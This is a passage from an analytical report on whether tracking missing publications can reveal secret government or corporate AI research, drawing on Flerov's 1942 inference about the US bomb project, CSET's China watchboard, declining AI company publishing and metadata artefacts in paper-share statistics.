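These arguments are good reasons to watch specialists and chips, but not to count papers. The 5,000 people in the estimate work at companies, which publish selectively, and a specialist can be well known to colleagues without publishing regularly. If 50 of them left for a secret project, recruiters and former co-workers might notice long before a bibliometrician did. Both treaty studies propose tracking the people themselves. Scher includes monitoring public research among 28 possible ways to verify a ban, but this means looking for forbidden results that have been published rather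 than for missing papers, and Scher expects it to work mainly against people who break the rules openly.

The size of the gap in the literature depends on where the project recruited its staff. If the government in the example had taken one person from each of 60 laboratories, it would have removed just as many authors, but no laboratory would have lost more than a few papers. The gap is visible only because all 60 came from one place and worked on one subject. The gap would also be larger in a country where most AI research is done in universities than in one where most is done in companies. Caixin reports that universities and public research institutes are still the backbone of AI research in mainland China, despite the influence of its leading companies, while corporate researchers are more widespread in the United States. The same recruitment drive might therefore remove more publishing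 scientists in China.

For a similar reason, publication monitoring, if it can detect hidden AI work at all, has a better chance with narrow military applications than with a secret attempt to build the most capable general model. A secret project on general-purpose language models could hire from companies and use open models, with little effect on any academic field. A project on drone swarms would need people who have flown them, and many of those people may work in a few public laboratories with long publication records.

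## Where has publication monitoring been used for warning, and what did it find?

The best-known case of inferring secret research from missing papers is from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov found that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. In AI, CSET came closest to building a warning system with its 2022 watchboard for China, which it followed with a study of Chinese papers on general AI.

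### Flerov's inference

In 1940, Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without a neutron hitting them. Soviet nuclear research stopped after Germany invaded in 1941, and Flerov tried to persuade colleagues and officials to restart it. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, he became more determined when he noticed the missing American papers. In April 1942, he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet nuclear program. The Nuclear Museum's timeline also lists a letter that year to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the program.

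American silence about Flerov's discovery may have been another clue. Igor Golovin, who worked with Kurchatov, recalled that the complete lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the United States was developing a bomb. This account is third-hand, because the bookseller Ptak quotes it from a book by the physicist Herbert York. If it is accurate, the Soviets were also watching for missing reactions, since such a discovery should have led American laboratories to repeat the experiment and publish the results.

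It is not clear how much Flerov's letter mattered, because Stalin's government also had spies. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the first secret reports on foreign bomb research to autumn 1941, about half a year before the letter. Soviet intelligence also obtained the Maud Report, in which a British committee told its government that an atomic bomb was feasible. In September 1942, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to resume uranium research. Kovalchuk and colleagues attribute the order to both the scientists' appeals and the intelligence.

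The Soviets learned much more from spies' reports than from the absence of American papers. Flerov could infer from that absence that the Americans were hiding something about fission, but not how far they had got or which designs worked. By September 1944, Kurchatov had about 3,000 pages of new material on the uranium problem to study. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence saved the Soviet project about a year.

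The drop in American papers on fission could still have helped the Soviets check what their spies supplied. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the British documents were fakes. Forgery would have been more plausible if American physicists had still been publishing freely, although neither account says that Beria made this comparison.

### How American physicists created the gap

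Physicists themselves, not the American government, stopped the publication of fission papers, succeeding on their second attempt. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes this using the physicists' letters and later interviews.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, led the first attempt in early 1939. He feared that each splitting uranium atom might release enough neutrons to split others, in a chain reaction that Nazi Germany could use for a bomb. When he suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" But by the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

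Several leading physicists agreed to cooperate, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. The French doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and worried about losing credit and funding if others published first. They also believed the secret was already out, because an American news service had confused their result with a different one from a Washington laboratory. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the bomb project, also blames an early American publication for Joliot's refusal.

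On April 22, 1939, French physicists published their estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. German scientists sent two separate letters to their authorities within weeks. Weart concludes that the French results led to official research programs in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. In this case, the warning came from a published paper, and scientists who read it knew exactly what their governments should investigate.

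The second attempt began in spring 1940, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee approved the papers it judged harmless and held back others, and within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on the subject. The government took no part. Its own uranium committee was almost inactive, and at an April meeting a naval observer had suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

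The publication gap in American journals opened in the summer of 1940 because physicists feared Germany, not because the government had a large project. An analyst who inferred such a project then would have been wrong, but the same inference from the same gap was correct by the time Flerov wrote to Stalin almost two years later.

Physicists also withheld a few papers before Breit's committee existed:

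- Szilard's calculations suggesting that a nuclear reactor could work.
- Herbert Anderson's doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons.
- Anderson and Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor.
- Louis Turner's prediction that a reactor would produce a new element that could also split. This was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb.

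These papers were important because German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly later in 1940 and gave up on it. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Counting publications would not have revealed that these papers were missing, because publication otherwise continued freely until Breit's committee took over. In June 1940, the *Physical Review* even printed the discovery of the first step toward plutonium, because the discoverers had not seen the connection with fission.

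Once the United States had this kind of censorship, people could learn about it without counting papers. During the war, TIME reported that two national scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

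This censorship covered many fields, which also makes missing nuclear physics papers weaker evidence of a bomb project. Their absence may only reflect a general policy. Flerov had another reason to be suspicious, because he understood why a country at war would want to hide fission research in particular.

Outsiders could not check what was missing until after the war. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement to the editor of the *Physical Review* that the army wanted to release scientific information whose release would not endanger national security.

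### Would Flerov's rule have worked in other countries?

Flerov inferred from missing nuclear papers that there was a secret bomb project, and his inference became famous because he was right. Applying the same rule to other countries with nuclear physicists is a fairer test. The table draws on Weart, Kovalchuk and colleagues, and The New York Review of Books.

| Country | Why nuclear papers stopped | Secret work toward a bomb in April 1942? |
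|---|---|---|
| United States | Physicists censored themselves from 1940 | Yes |
| Britain | Scientists withheld work of military interest after war began in 1939 | Yes |
| Germany | Scientists withheld work of military interest after war began in 1939 | Yes, but progress was stalling |
| Soviet Union | Most physicists moved to other war work in 1941 | No |

The rule gives the right answer for three of the four countries, the same score an analyst would have got by guessing "yes" for every country. Most countries able to investigate a bomb had good reason to do so, because a world war began months after the discovery of fission. The rule would have been more useful if it had distinguished the exception from the other three countries.

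The Soviet Union is the exception because its nuclear physicists were working on other military problems. Kurchatov refused to continue pure research after the invasion and went to the Black Sea port of Sevastopol to protect ships from German magnetic mines. His team demagnetized more than 50 ships from late August to late October 1941.

To a foreign analyst tracking Kurchatov by name, his move would have looked like a strong sign of a bomb project, but the state had redirected him to other military work. In 1943, he took charge of a new laboratory that was working toward a bomb. The journals would probably have contained no nuclear papers by him before or after this second change, so they could not have shown when his bomb work began.

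Western officials later underestimated the Soviet project. According to The New York Review of Books, many Western politicians and military people thought in 1945 that the Soviets would need many years to make a bomb. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. Many Western scientists had made better guesses because they had met Soviet scientists, mostly before contact became nearly impossible in 1937.

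An analyst can also reach the right conclusion from irrelevant evidence. In January 1939, Szilard learned that a visitor at Columbia had received a telegram from Paris that said "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET." He concluded that Joliot was working on fission and hiding the results. He was right about the fission work, but Weart found that Joliot had begun those experiments only after the visitor left Paris, and that nobody knows what the telegram was about. Szilard's inference would still count as a success if it were scored by its outcome.

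### CSET's watchboard for China

The largest effort to monitor foreign research may be China's. Hannas and colleagues write that China has run a network since 1958 to collect public information on foreign science and technology, mainly from the United States, and that the network employs about 100,000 people. They describe it more as a way to find technology worth acquiring than as an early-warning system, so its size is little evidence that monitoring can detect secret work.

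Their watchboard was meant to provide warning. Hannas and colleagues thought there was little chance that China would let foreigners inspect its AI facilities, so other countries would have to follow its progress from outside. They divided the research into three areas:

- Mainstream computing approaches, such as machine learning.
- Brain-inspired AI, including efforts to map or simulate whole brains.
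- Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine.

They described some 30 organizations working in these areas and used them to start a database. They then added Chinese presenters at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors from Chinese journals. The database would link people to their institutions and co-authors.

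The watchboard would search for new developments. At regular intervals, software would search the database, CSET's collection of academic papers, and internet and news sources for 100 to 200 Chinese and English terms, including the names of some scientists. Matches would produce alerts for human analysts to review.

Hannas and colleagues drew up a list of 31 general indicators and 20 research topics to watch for. The general indicators include larger budgets, new buildings, imported specialists and increased breeding of monkeys and other primates. Two others, "black" AI programs and the "disappearance" of significant researchers or lines of research, relate directly to hidden work.

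The watchboard's software was poorly suited to the second of these. A keyword search can detect that a scientist's name has appeared, but detecting a disappearance also requires a baseline for how often the name should appear and how long a gap is unusual. The study does not set one. Chinese authors are also hard to follow by name, because many names that differ in Chinese characters look the same in the Latin alphabet. In a later study, the CSET team could not find the Chinese characters for 30 percent of the first authors named in English-language publications.

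Hannas and colleagues describe two early trials of their monitoring, one of which they call a success and the other a failure.

The success concerned Xiamen University, where the AGI researcher Hugo de Garis had run an "artificial brain" project from 2008 to 2011. A 2017 survey of AGI projects around the world no longer listed the university. When the CSET team searched again in 2021, they found a new AI institute, professors who discussed AGI, and papers written with China's leading technology companies, including 93 with Tencent. They concluded that the university was probably returning to AGI research, though it may never have stopped.

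This is weak evidence that the method works. The team acknowledged that it had not found a "hot" AGI program at the university, and it cites no later event that confirmed its conclusion. The co-authored papers show that researchers at Xiamen worked with the companies, but not that this work was on AGI. The case is more useful as a warning against treating every gap in publication as a sign of secrecy. The university's AGI papers had declined for a time after de Garis's project ended, which might have raised a false alarm, but nothing in the study suggests that its researchers had moved to secret work.

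Hannas and colleagues failed to notice a growing center of AI research in Wuhan until mid-2021. They thought they should have paid more attention to the city because China has sometimes moved sensitive research to its interior since the 1950s. They had earlier noticed that a scientist at a Wuhan university had received a $10.2 million government grant for brain mapping, but dismissed it as an outlier. The grant was larger than the combined value of the 69 ordinary grants for AI and brain research that they had found for 2018.

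They became suspicious after ranking institutions by the number of AI papers they published in Chinese journals. Three institutions in Wuhan were in the top 20 in 2020. The table compares them with Renmin University in Beijing, which had the fastest growth in the top 20.

| Institution | Papers in 2015 (rank) | Papers in 2020 (rank) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan University School of Information Management | 1,037 (1st) | 1,249 (2nd) | 20% |
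| Wuhan University of Technology | 345 (42nd) | 632 (17th) | 83% |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Wuhan | 459 (25th) | 595 (20th) | 30% |
| Renmin University of China, Beijing | 221 (80th) | 770 (7th) | 248% |

The high ranking of the School of Information Management in Wuhan surprised the team most. But the school had already ranked first in 2015, and its output had grown slowly since. A system designed to detect sudden changes would have missed it and flagged Renmin University instead. To notice Wuhan, the analysts had to look at the level of output and ask why so many papers came from one city.

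The work in Wuhan was public. The city opened an AI computing center in May 2021, and that month Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation announced plans for a general AI platform there. The team missed the center's opening at the time. If experienced analysts can overlook a public program of this size, they could easily overlook a secret one.

The watchboard was still a pilot project when the study appeared. Hannas and colleagues wrote that it would become fully operational once it had a permanent owner and funding, expert benchmarks and better software. They proposed a staff of about 11. They did not report how many alerts the system had produced or how many were correct, and they acknowledged that progress toward general AI was hard to score because experts disagree on what general AI is.

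### Can papers reveal what a country intends?

In 2023, CSET published a follow-up study of Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022. China's 2017 national AI plan had named general AI as a goal, and leading scientists said they were pursuing it. CSET wanted to know whether their published research supported this claim.

1. They chose 12 subjects that might contribute to general AI, including memory, reasoning, robotics and brain-like computer chips, and wrote search terms in Chinese and English.
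2. They searched academic databases and the internet. They removed pure neuroscience and most routine applications, such as self-driving cars.
3. They scored the remaining papers. A paper earned two points if an expert judged it important and one point each for a leading journal, government funding, many citations and many downloads. They then looked for other work by the authors of papers with at least three points.
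4. They added papers from further searches, including work by top scientists whom CSET had already identified, and removed those they judged irrelevant.

This left 850 papers with more than 2,000 authors. The papers covered all 12 subjects, and the team concluded that China's claims to be working toward general AI were genuine.

The collection shows that Chinese scientists were doing relevant research, but their intentions are less clear. Researchers may study robot navigation or machine memory for many reasons other than general AI. Only 61 of the 850 papers, or 7 percent, discussed AGI without addressing one of the specific subjects. The team also did not collect papers from other countries for comparison. If scientists in Britain or Japan published on the same 12 subjects, the Chinese papers would be weak evidence of a special Chinese plan.

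CSET's earlier work also influenced the results. The team found papers from 17 of the 20 organizations it had previously identified as working on AGI. These 17 averaged 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions, and the team took this as confirmation of its earlier choices. But some of the searches had started from scientists identified in CSET's own research or from studies featured on the websites of Chinese AI institutes, so organizations that CSET already knew about were more likely to appear.

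The study found that most of the research took place in Beijing. It credits five institutions there with 587 papers, or 70 percent of the collection. That figure is the sum of the institutions' separate counts, so it seems to count joint papers more than once. Two of the five, the Institute of Automation and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, belong to the same academy and may have many joint papers, so the true share could be well below 70 percent.

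None of the 12 institutions with the most papers was in Wuhan, although Hannas and colleagues had described the city as a potential AGI center a year earlier. The CSET team suggests that Beijing may do the research while Wuhan and other places test and deploy the resulting systems. This is plausible, but if so, a count of research papers would give little warning of where a country deploys its systems.

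The general conclusion has held up well. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model showed that a Chinese company could build highly capable general-purpose AI. But R1 is a large language model, a type of system the CSET team included but did not focus on, and DeepSeek did not exist during the years the study covers. The papers were a better guide to whether China was serious than to which organization or method would succeed.

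The team also named several limits of its work. Countries do not usually share strategic research, so publications may give an incomplete view. The team could not read the full text of Chinese theses, whose titles suggested that they might contain a higher proportion of relevant work than the journals did. Outsiders can inspect the 850 papers but cannot reproduce the expert judgments used to select them. The method took so much labor that the team said it could not continue without more automation and institutional support.

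The team warns that restricting access to journals can lead rivals to make false assumptions. It cites the "missile gap," the mistaken American belief during the Cold War that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. A country that cannot see its rival's research may assume the worst, spy more and restrict its own publications, which would alarm the rival. An analyst who treats every new gap in publications as a sign of hidden work could contribute to this cycle.

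### Could monitoring verify an AI agreement?

The CSET team calls unverifiable agreements "risky" and urges the United States and China to keep their scientific research visible to each other. That would help each side follow the other's open research, but it would not by itself show whether either side was keeping an agreement to stop some of that research.

If an agreement bans a line of research, laboratories that obey will stop publishing on it, and so will laboratories that continue in secret. A sudden stop in publications that might have been suspicious before the agreement will therefore be expected after it. For example, suppose 100 laboratories publish on a method for training more capable models before it is banned. If 99 then stop the work and one continues secretly, all 100 will have the same gap in their records.

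Publication monitoring could still catch open violations, as Scher suggests. It might also help inspectors draw up a list of people with relevant skills when the agreement takes effect. The inspectors would then have to use interviews, employment records or visits to find out what those people were doing.

Publication data would be even harder to interpret under an agreement that restricted only publication. Under Breit's system, physicists continued their research and shared sensitive papers with a small group of colleagues. An outsider who saw only the journals could not have told whether American physicists had stopped working on fission or had only stopped publishing.

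### How often has monitoring been right?

A warning system can be judged by the share of its alarms that are correct and by the share of hidden projects it detects. Neither share can be calculated from these cases. Flerov raised one correct alarm, but there is no list of other scientists who noticed missing papers and reached the wrong conclusion. Historians would have been much less likely to record them.

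Flerov's success shows that a person can detect a secret project by monitoring publications, but not how much to trust the next alarm. Even if his case had been chosen at random, it would be only one case, and a method whose alarms were correct only 5 percent of the time would still have a 1 in 20 chance of being right on its first alarm.

The rate of correct alarms for AI is still unknown, and CSET's work does not provide it. Its two trials concerned public research, and the team judged one a success without independent confirmation. The 2023 study looked for evidence that open research existed, so it could not measure how often missing papers indicate secret work.

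## How does commercial secrecy change the reading?

Companies now build most of the leading AI systems, and they have been publishing less about them, for reasons that may not involve any government. According to Stanford HAI, companies working alone made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, while universities working alone made one. Yet the number of company papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024.

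Someone who didn't know these figures described companies might well suspect a secret program, since the organizations building the most advanced systems were disappearing from the top of the literature. An analyst of AI can't rule out a commercial motive, as Flerov more or less could in 1942, when American physicists had no products based on fission to sell.

### How far have company papers declined?

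The fall from 19 papers to six is too large to be mostly chance. If companies' true share had stayed at about an eighth of the list, the counts for two years would typically differ by about five, not 13. But Stanford HAI counts companies' joint papers with universities separately. Google still appears on seven of the 2024 papers, one more than the industry total, so at least one of them must have had co-authors outside industry. Companies may have replaced some of their own papers with joint ones, which would lower the count without making them more secretive.

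Conference records also show a decline. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that the share of papers acknowledging company funding at ten leading conferences rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The decline began before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so the race to sell chatbots can't have started it. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that large companies were publishing more through their own channels. They note that OpenAI already published mostly that way, so it had little conference output that could decline.

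*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has declined since. The conferences grew from 1,206 papers a year to 12,026 over the whole period, so companies may have published more papers even as their share fell. If they went from 30 percent of 5,000 papers to 20 percent of 12,000, for example, their output would have risen from 1,500 to 2,400.

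*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), however, found that the rate of industry collaboration on language-processing papers grew slightly from 2020 to 2024. Secrecy should have reduced collaboration most in this area, because language models are the most commercially valuable part of AI. Companies seem most likely to have kept writing with academics but published less of their own best work, which would fit the other findings. If so, a count of papers with a company's name on them would miss much of the change.

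### What do companies still publish?

In an earlier example, government reviewers removed test results from a drone laboratory's papers before the papers stopped appearing. Coakley and colleagues found a different pattern in company papers when they checked each experimental paper for seven items that help others repeat the work, such as code, data and hardware details. Academic papers usually included more of these items than company papers up to 2017, but company papers have usually included more since 2018.

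Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still submit may be "essentially academic research" by people trained in universities. Companies may share the code because it no longer gives them an edge. If so, company papers look more open because the sensitive ones are missing.

The secrecy is easier to see in the models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came out without their training code and only four had fully open code. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their largest models. An analyst looking for missing technical details would therefore find the companies unusually open in their conference papers but unusually secretive about their products.

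Companies are also selective about which subjects they publish on. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that corporate AI research tends to concentrate on aligning and testing models before release. A company might keep publishing on safety but withhold its training methods, and anyone judging its work by its papers would wrongly think it had changed fields.

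### How the laboratories came to publish less

The best-documented policy change is at Google DeepMind. On April 1, 2025, the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had tightened its rules on releasing research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the story relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine Google today releasing the transformer papers, which described the design behind almost all current language models.

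A fixed delay would reduce publication only temporarily. Suppose a laboratory that writes 100 papers a year starts holding 40 of them for six months. In the first year, about 20 papers would slip into the next, and the count would fall to 80. Each later year would lose 20 papers to the next but gain 20 from the one before, so the count would return to 100. A lasting decline would have to come from papers that reviewers reject or that researchers no longer bother to write.

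Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that, according to researchers, besides breakthroughs DeepMind also held back results in which Google's own models did badly and studies of weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint in December 2025, when WIRED reported that it had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as the jobs AI might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two employees left over the issue. According to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025), OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the scope of its economic research team. If the complaint is right, some of the missing papers would have embarrassed the company without helping a competitor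 or a foreign army. An analyst who assumes that a company hides only its most important work will overestimate the importance of what is missing.

The clearest evidence of secrecy at Anthropic is the missing training details, while the evidence on Meta is more indirect. Meta has produced 86 notable models since 2014, more than any organization except Google, but only three of them in 2025. Its share of downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, is also much smaller than it once was. These figures show that Meta has become a less important source of models for outsiders, but not that it has a stricter policy on publishing papers.

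In June 2026, The Information described the cut in published research as a general move by frontier AI companies. It reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was encouraging academics to publish more openly in response. In the second half of the year, the American government also began to influence what companies disclosed, as the cryptography case showed.

### Chinese companies and open models

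Several leading Chinese companies instead release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often with a technical report. Shen (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post in July that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had recently become the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks. Foreign researchers can test such models themselves, and author lists like DeepSeek's show who built them. But a company may have better models that it has not released, so these sources don't show everything it is working on.

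Openness can be a commercial strategy too. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) argues that wider use of Chinese models abroad would create export markets for the country's chips and cloud services. A company that is catching up has good reason to win users by giving a model away. If it takes the lead, it may have the same reasons for secrecy as Google, so a switch to closed models would be weak evidence of state involvement.

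The Chinese government may also limit this openness. On July 7, 2026, Reuters reported that regulators had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other large companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open-weight ones. Ten days later, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China would promote its open-source models around the world. Tan writes that Beijing wants other countries to depend on Chinese technology but also wants to control its most valuable parts. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen, thinks China may decide that open models with strong hacking or biological capabilities are too dangerous to release.

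If Beijing imposed such limits, several companies might stop releasing their most advanced models abroad in the same month. Foreign analysts could correctly attribute the sudden halt in releases to the state, but they would be wrong to infer a new secret program if the companies were still selling the same models to Chinese customers. Technical reports might also disappear, depending on how the rules were written.

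### Why did Google lose first place?

Google ranked first in the 2022 edition of the talent tracker now run by the Carnegie Endowment, but Peking University ranked first in the 2025 edition. Stan reports that Tsinghua University came second and South Korea's KAIST third, so universities took all three top places. Google may have dropped because researchers left, because they stayed but stopped publishing at NeurIPS, or because its output didn't keep pace with the conference's growth.

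The third explanation is that the conference grew, which can lower a company's share of authors even without departures or secrecy. NeurIPS accepted 2.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If a company had 400 authors in both years while the total rose from 10,000 to 22,000, its share would fall from 4 percent to 1.8 percent, and any university that had grown with the conference could overtake it.

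Google's 2022 position is also less certain than its 2025 one, because the earlier edition used a much smaller random sample. If that sample had contained 1,000 authors, 40 of them from Google, chance could easily have moved Google's count by six in either direction, enough to change the order of institutions with similar counts.

Departures to China probably explain little of the fall, since few of the US-based researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study moved there. Chinese companies do recruit openly, and KrASIA reports that Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS 2025 to attract people back from abroad, and that Yao Shunyu, a top OpenAI researcher, had moved to Tencent. But a researcher who left Google for an American startup or university would lower Google's rank as much as one who left for China, and the national totals would not show the move.

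Some researchers also have two employers. He Kaiming, who co-wrote one of the most cited papers of the century, has a tenured post at MIT and is a distinguished scientist at Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). A ranking that allows only one employer per person would have to omit one of his affiliations.

There is better evidence that some Google researchers have stayed but changed their work. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* recounts a July 2026 Financial Times report that Google had, within the past year, reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold papers. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and won its leaders a Nobel Prize. That August, Fortune (2026) described Google's models as behind the American frontier and quoted a source who said the company usually responds to underperformance with a large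 reorganization.

The AlphaFold case could easily produce a false alarm. An analyst with a fixed list of its authors might see most of them stop writing about proteins, a field with obvious relevance to biological weapons, at about the same time. The reported cause was a company's decision about its priorities. But the reassignments came too late to explain the 2025 ranking, because papers for that conference were due in May 2025. The stricter publication rules, in force by April, fit the dates better.

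Ma and Yang's key findings concern jobs and visa rules, which Ma describes as a pull and a push, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). These findings help explain where people work, but they do not cover someone who still works at Google and no longer publishes.

The omission of company researchers who don't publish could affect China's lead over the United States, which was 41 percent of elite researchers to 34. Companies account for about a quarter of American AI papers and 18 percent of Chinese ones, by Stanford HAI's count. If the American figure also holds for NeurIPS authors, company staff make up 8.5 of the 34 percentage points. If secrecy has halved their number, adding the missing American authors back would raise the American share to 39 percent and lower the Chinese share to 38 percent. The United States would then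 be slightly ahead, though still below its 2022 share of 46 percent. Nobody knows whether secrecy has halved the number, and Chinese companies may have missing authors too.

A direct test would check where Google's 2022 NeurIPS authors worked in 2025 and whether they had published. Counting those still at Google without new papers would measure the effect of secrecy and reassignment, and counting those with new employers would measure departures. The Carnegie study cannot be used for this because it started from people who published in 2025. Lists of contributors to AI products could help find those who did not, since they can include employees who never appear at a conference. 凤凰网 cites an Economist analysis of the people who worked on OpenAI's GPT-5, which found that 15 percent had a degree from a Chinese university.

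The fall in Google's rank is weak evidence that the company lost researchers, because the growth of the conference could explain much of the fall. Nobody has measured how much secrecy contributed.

### Signs of a commercial motive

When a group at a company stops publishing, an analyst can look for signs that the company is protecting a product rather than working for a government.

| What to check | More likely with commercial secrecy | More likely with state secrecy |
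|---|---|---|
| Timing | A related product follows the silence | No related product appears |
| Patents | Applications on the subject continue | Applications on the subject stop |
| Hiring and marketing | Open job advertisements and sales | Closed recruitment or security clearances |
| Competitors | They go quiet on the same subject | They keep publishing |
| Universities and state institutes | They keep publishing | They go quiet too |

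The case for relying on these signs is that a company has to sell its products, reassure investors and recruit staff, and each of these leaves public traces. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* offers a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Ho (2026) used job descriptions to infer Chinese laboratories' strategies. Job postings appear long before an annual count of papers is complete, and an unusual demand for security clearances might stand out in them.

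Comparing organizations is probably the strongest check on whether silence has a commercial motive. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic compete in the same market and have all become less open about how they train their models, so competition is enough to explain the change. It would be a poor explanation for silence at a university or a state institute, which usually has no product to protect. Academic institutions produced 68 percent of AI papers in 2024. Government institutions produced 12 percent worldwide and 25 percent in China, so there should be enough Chinese papers for an analyst to notice if state institutes stopped publishing on a subject. Academic researchers have also become more open. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. A university laboratory that started withholding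 both would be going against a strong trend.

A product launch after a gap in a company's publications is weak evidence that the company was withholding research. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, or one about every 19 days, so almost any gap in its publications will soon be followed by a launch. The timing matters only if the product uses the missing research, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it does. A lack of patents is also ambiguous. General training methods are hard to patent, and a company may keep one secret because it could not easily prove that a competitor was using it.

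### When companies work for the state

These signs can fail completely if a company serves both customers and a government. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers and assigns 50 of them to a secret military project. The other 950 would still produce models, patents and job openings, so the company would look entirely commercial. If the ministry had chosen the company instead of its own institutes, those institutes would keep publishing as before. All five checks would point to commercial secrecy and miss the 50 researchers doing military work.

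A government can also cause several companies to publish less at the same time, a pattern that normally suggests competition. The regulators who met Alibaba and ByteDance were discussing a rule that would apply to several companies. If those companies all published less afterward, an analyst who had missed the Reuters report might attribute the drop to rivalry between them.

The same problem exists in the United States. According to Shen, Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and limited it to a select group of American organizations. In June, Tan writes, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. It later eased the restrictions on one of them, Fable, but in July Mythos was still available only to selected American organizations. A foreign researcher refused access to Mythos could not have told from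 the refusal alone whether the company or the government was responsible.

The checks are more useful when applied to a single subject than to a whole company. If a company stops publishing on something it has never sold, such as code-breaking, its product launches and job advertisements in other areas do not explain why it stopped. Most military uses of AI are harder to separate from civilian ones. If the drone group joined a manufacturer that sold crop-spraying drones to farmers and reconnaissance drones to the navy, the same research could serve both products. The company would have a commercial reason to keep the group's methods secret, whether or not the navy had asked it to.

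## Which changes come from the databases and from publishing habits?

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put China's share of the world's AI papers at 23.2 percent for 2023, and the 2026 edition put it at 17.8 percent for 2024, a fall of almost a quarter. Taken at face value, these figures mean that China published about 10,000 fewer AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, while the world published 15,000 more.

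The American share also fell, from 9.2 to 7.3 percent. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reports the drop as 3 percentage points, perhaps because it had revised its figure for 2023.

Most of the change came from the records. OpenAlex, the index that Stanford HAI uses, had no country for 20.7 percent of the 2023 papers and 39.3 percent of the 2024 papers. Stanford HAI says the jump probably reflects "changes in metadata coverage," meaning changes in the details that the index holds about each paper. As the unlabeled part of the total grew, every country's share of the total shrank. Leaving out the unlabeled papers corrects for this:

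share of papers with a known country = share of all papers ÷ (1 − share with no known country)

For China in 2024, this gives 17.76 ÷ 0.6075, or 29.2 percent.

| | All papers, 2023 | All papers, 2024 | Known country, 2023 | Known country, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 11.1% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
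| India | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Rest of the world | 22.5% | 17.1% | 28.4% | 28.1% |

China's fall disappears, and the American one turns into a slight rise.

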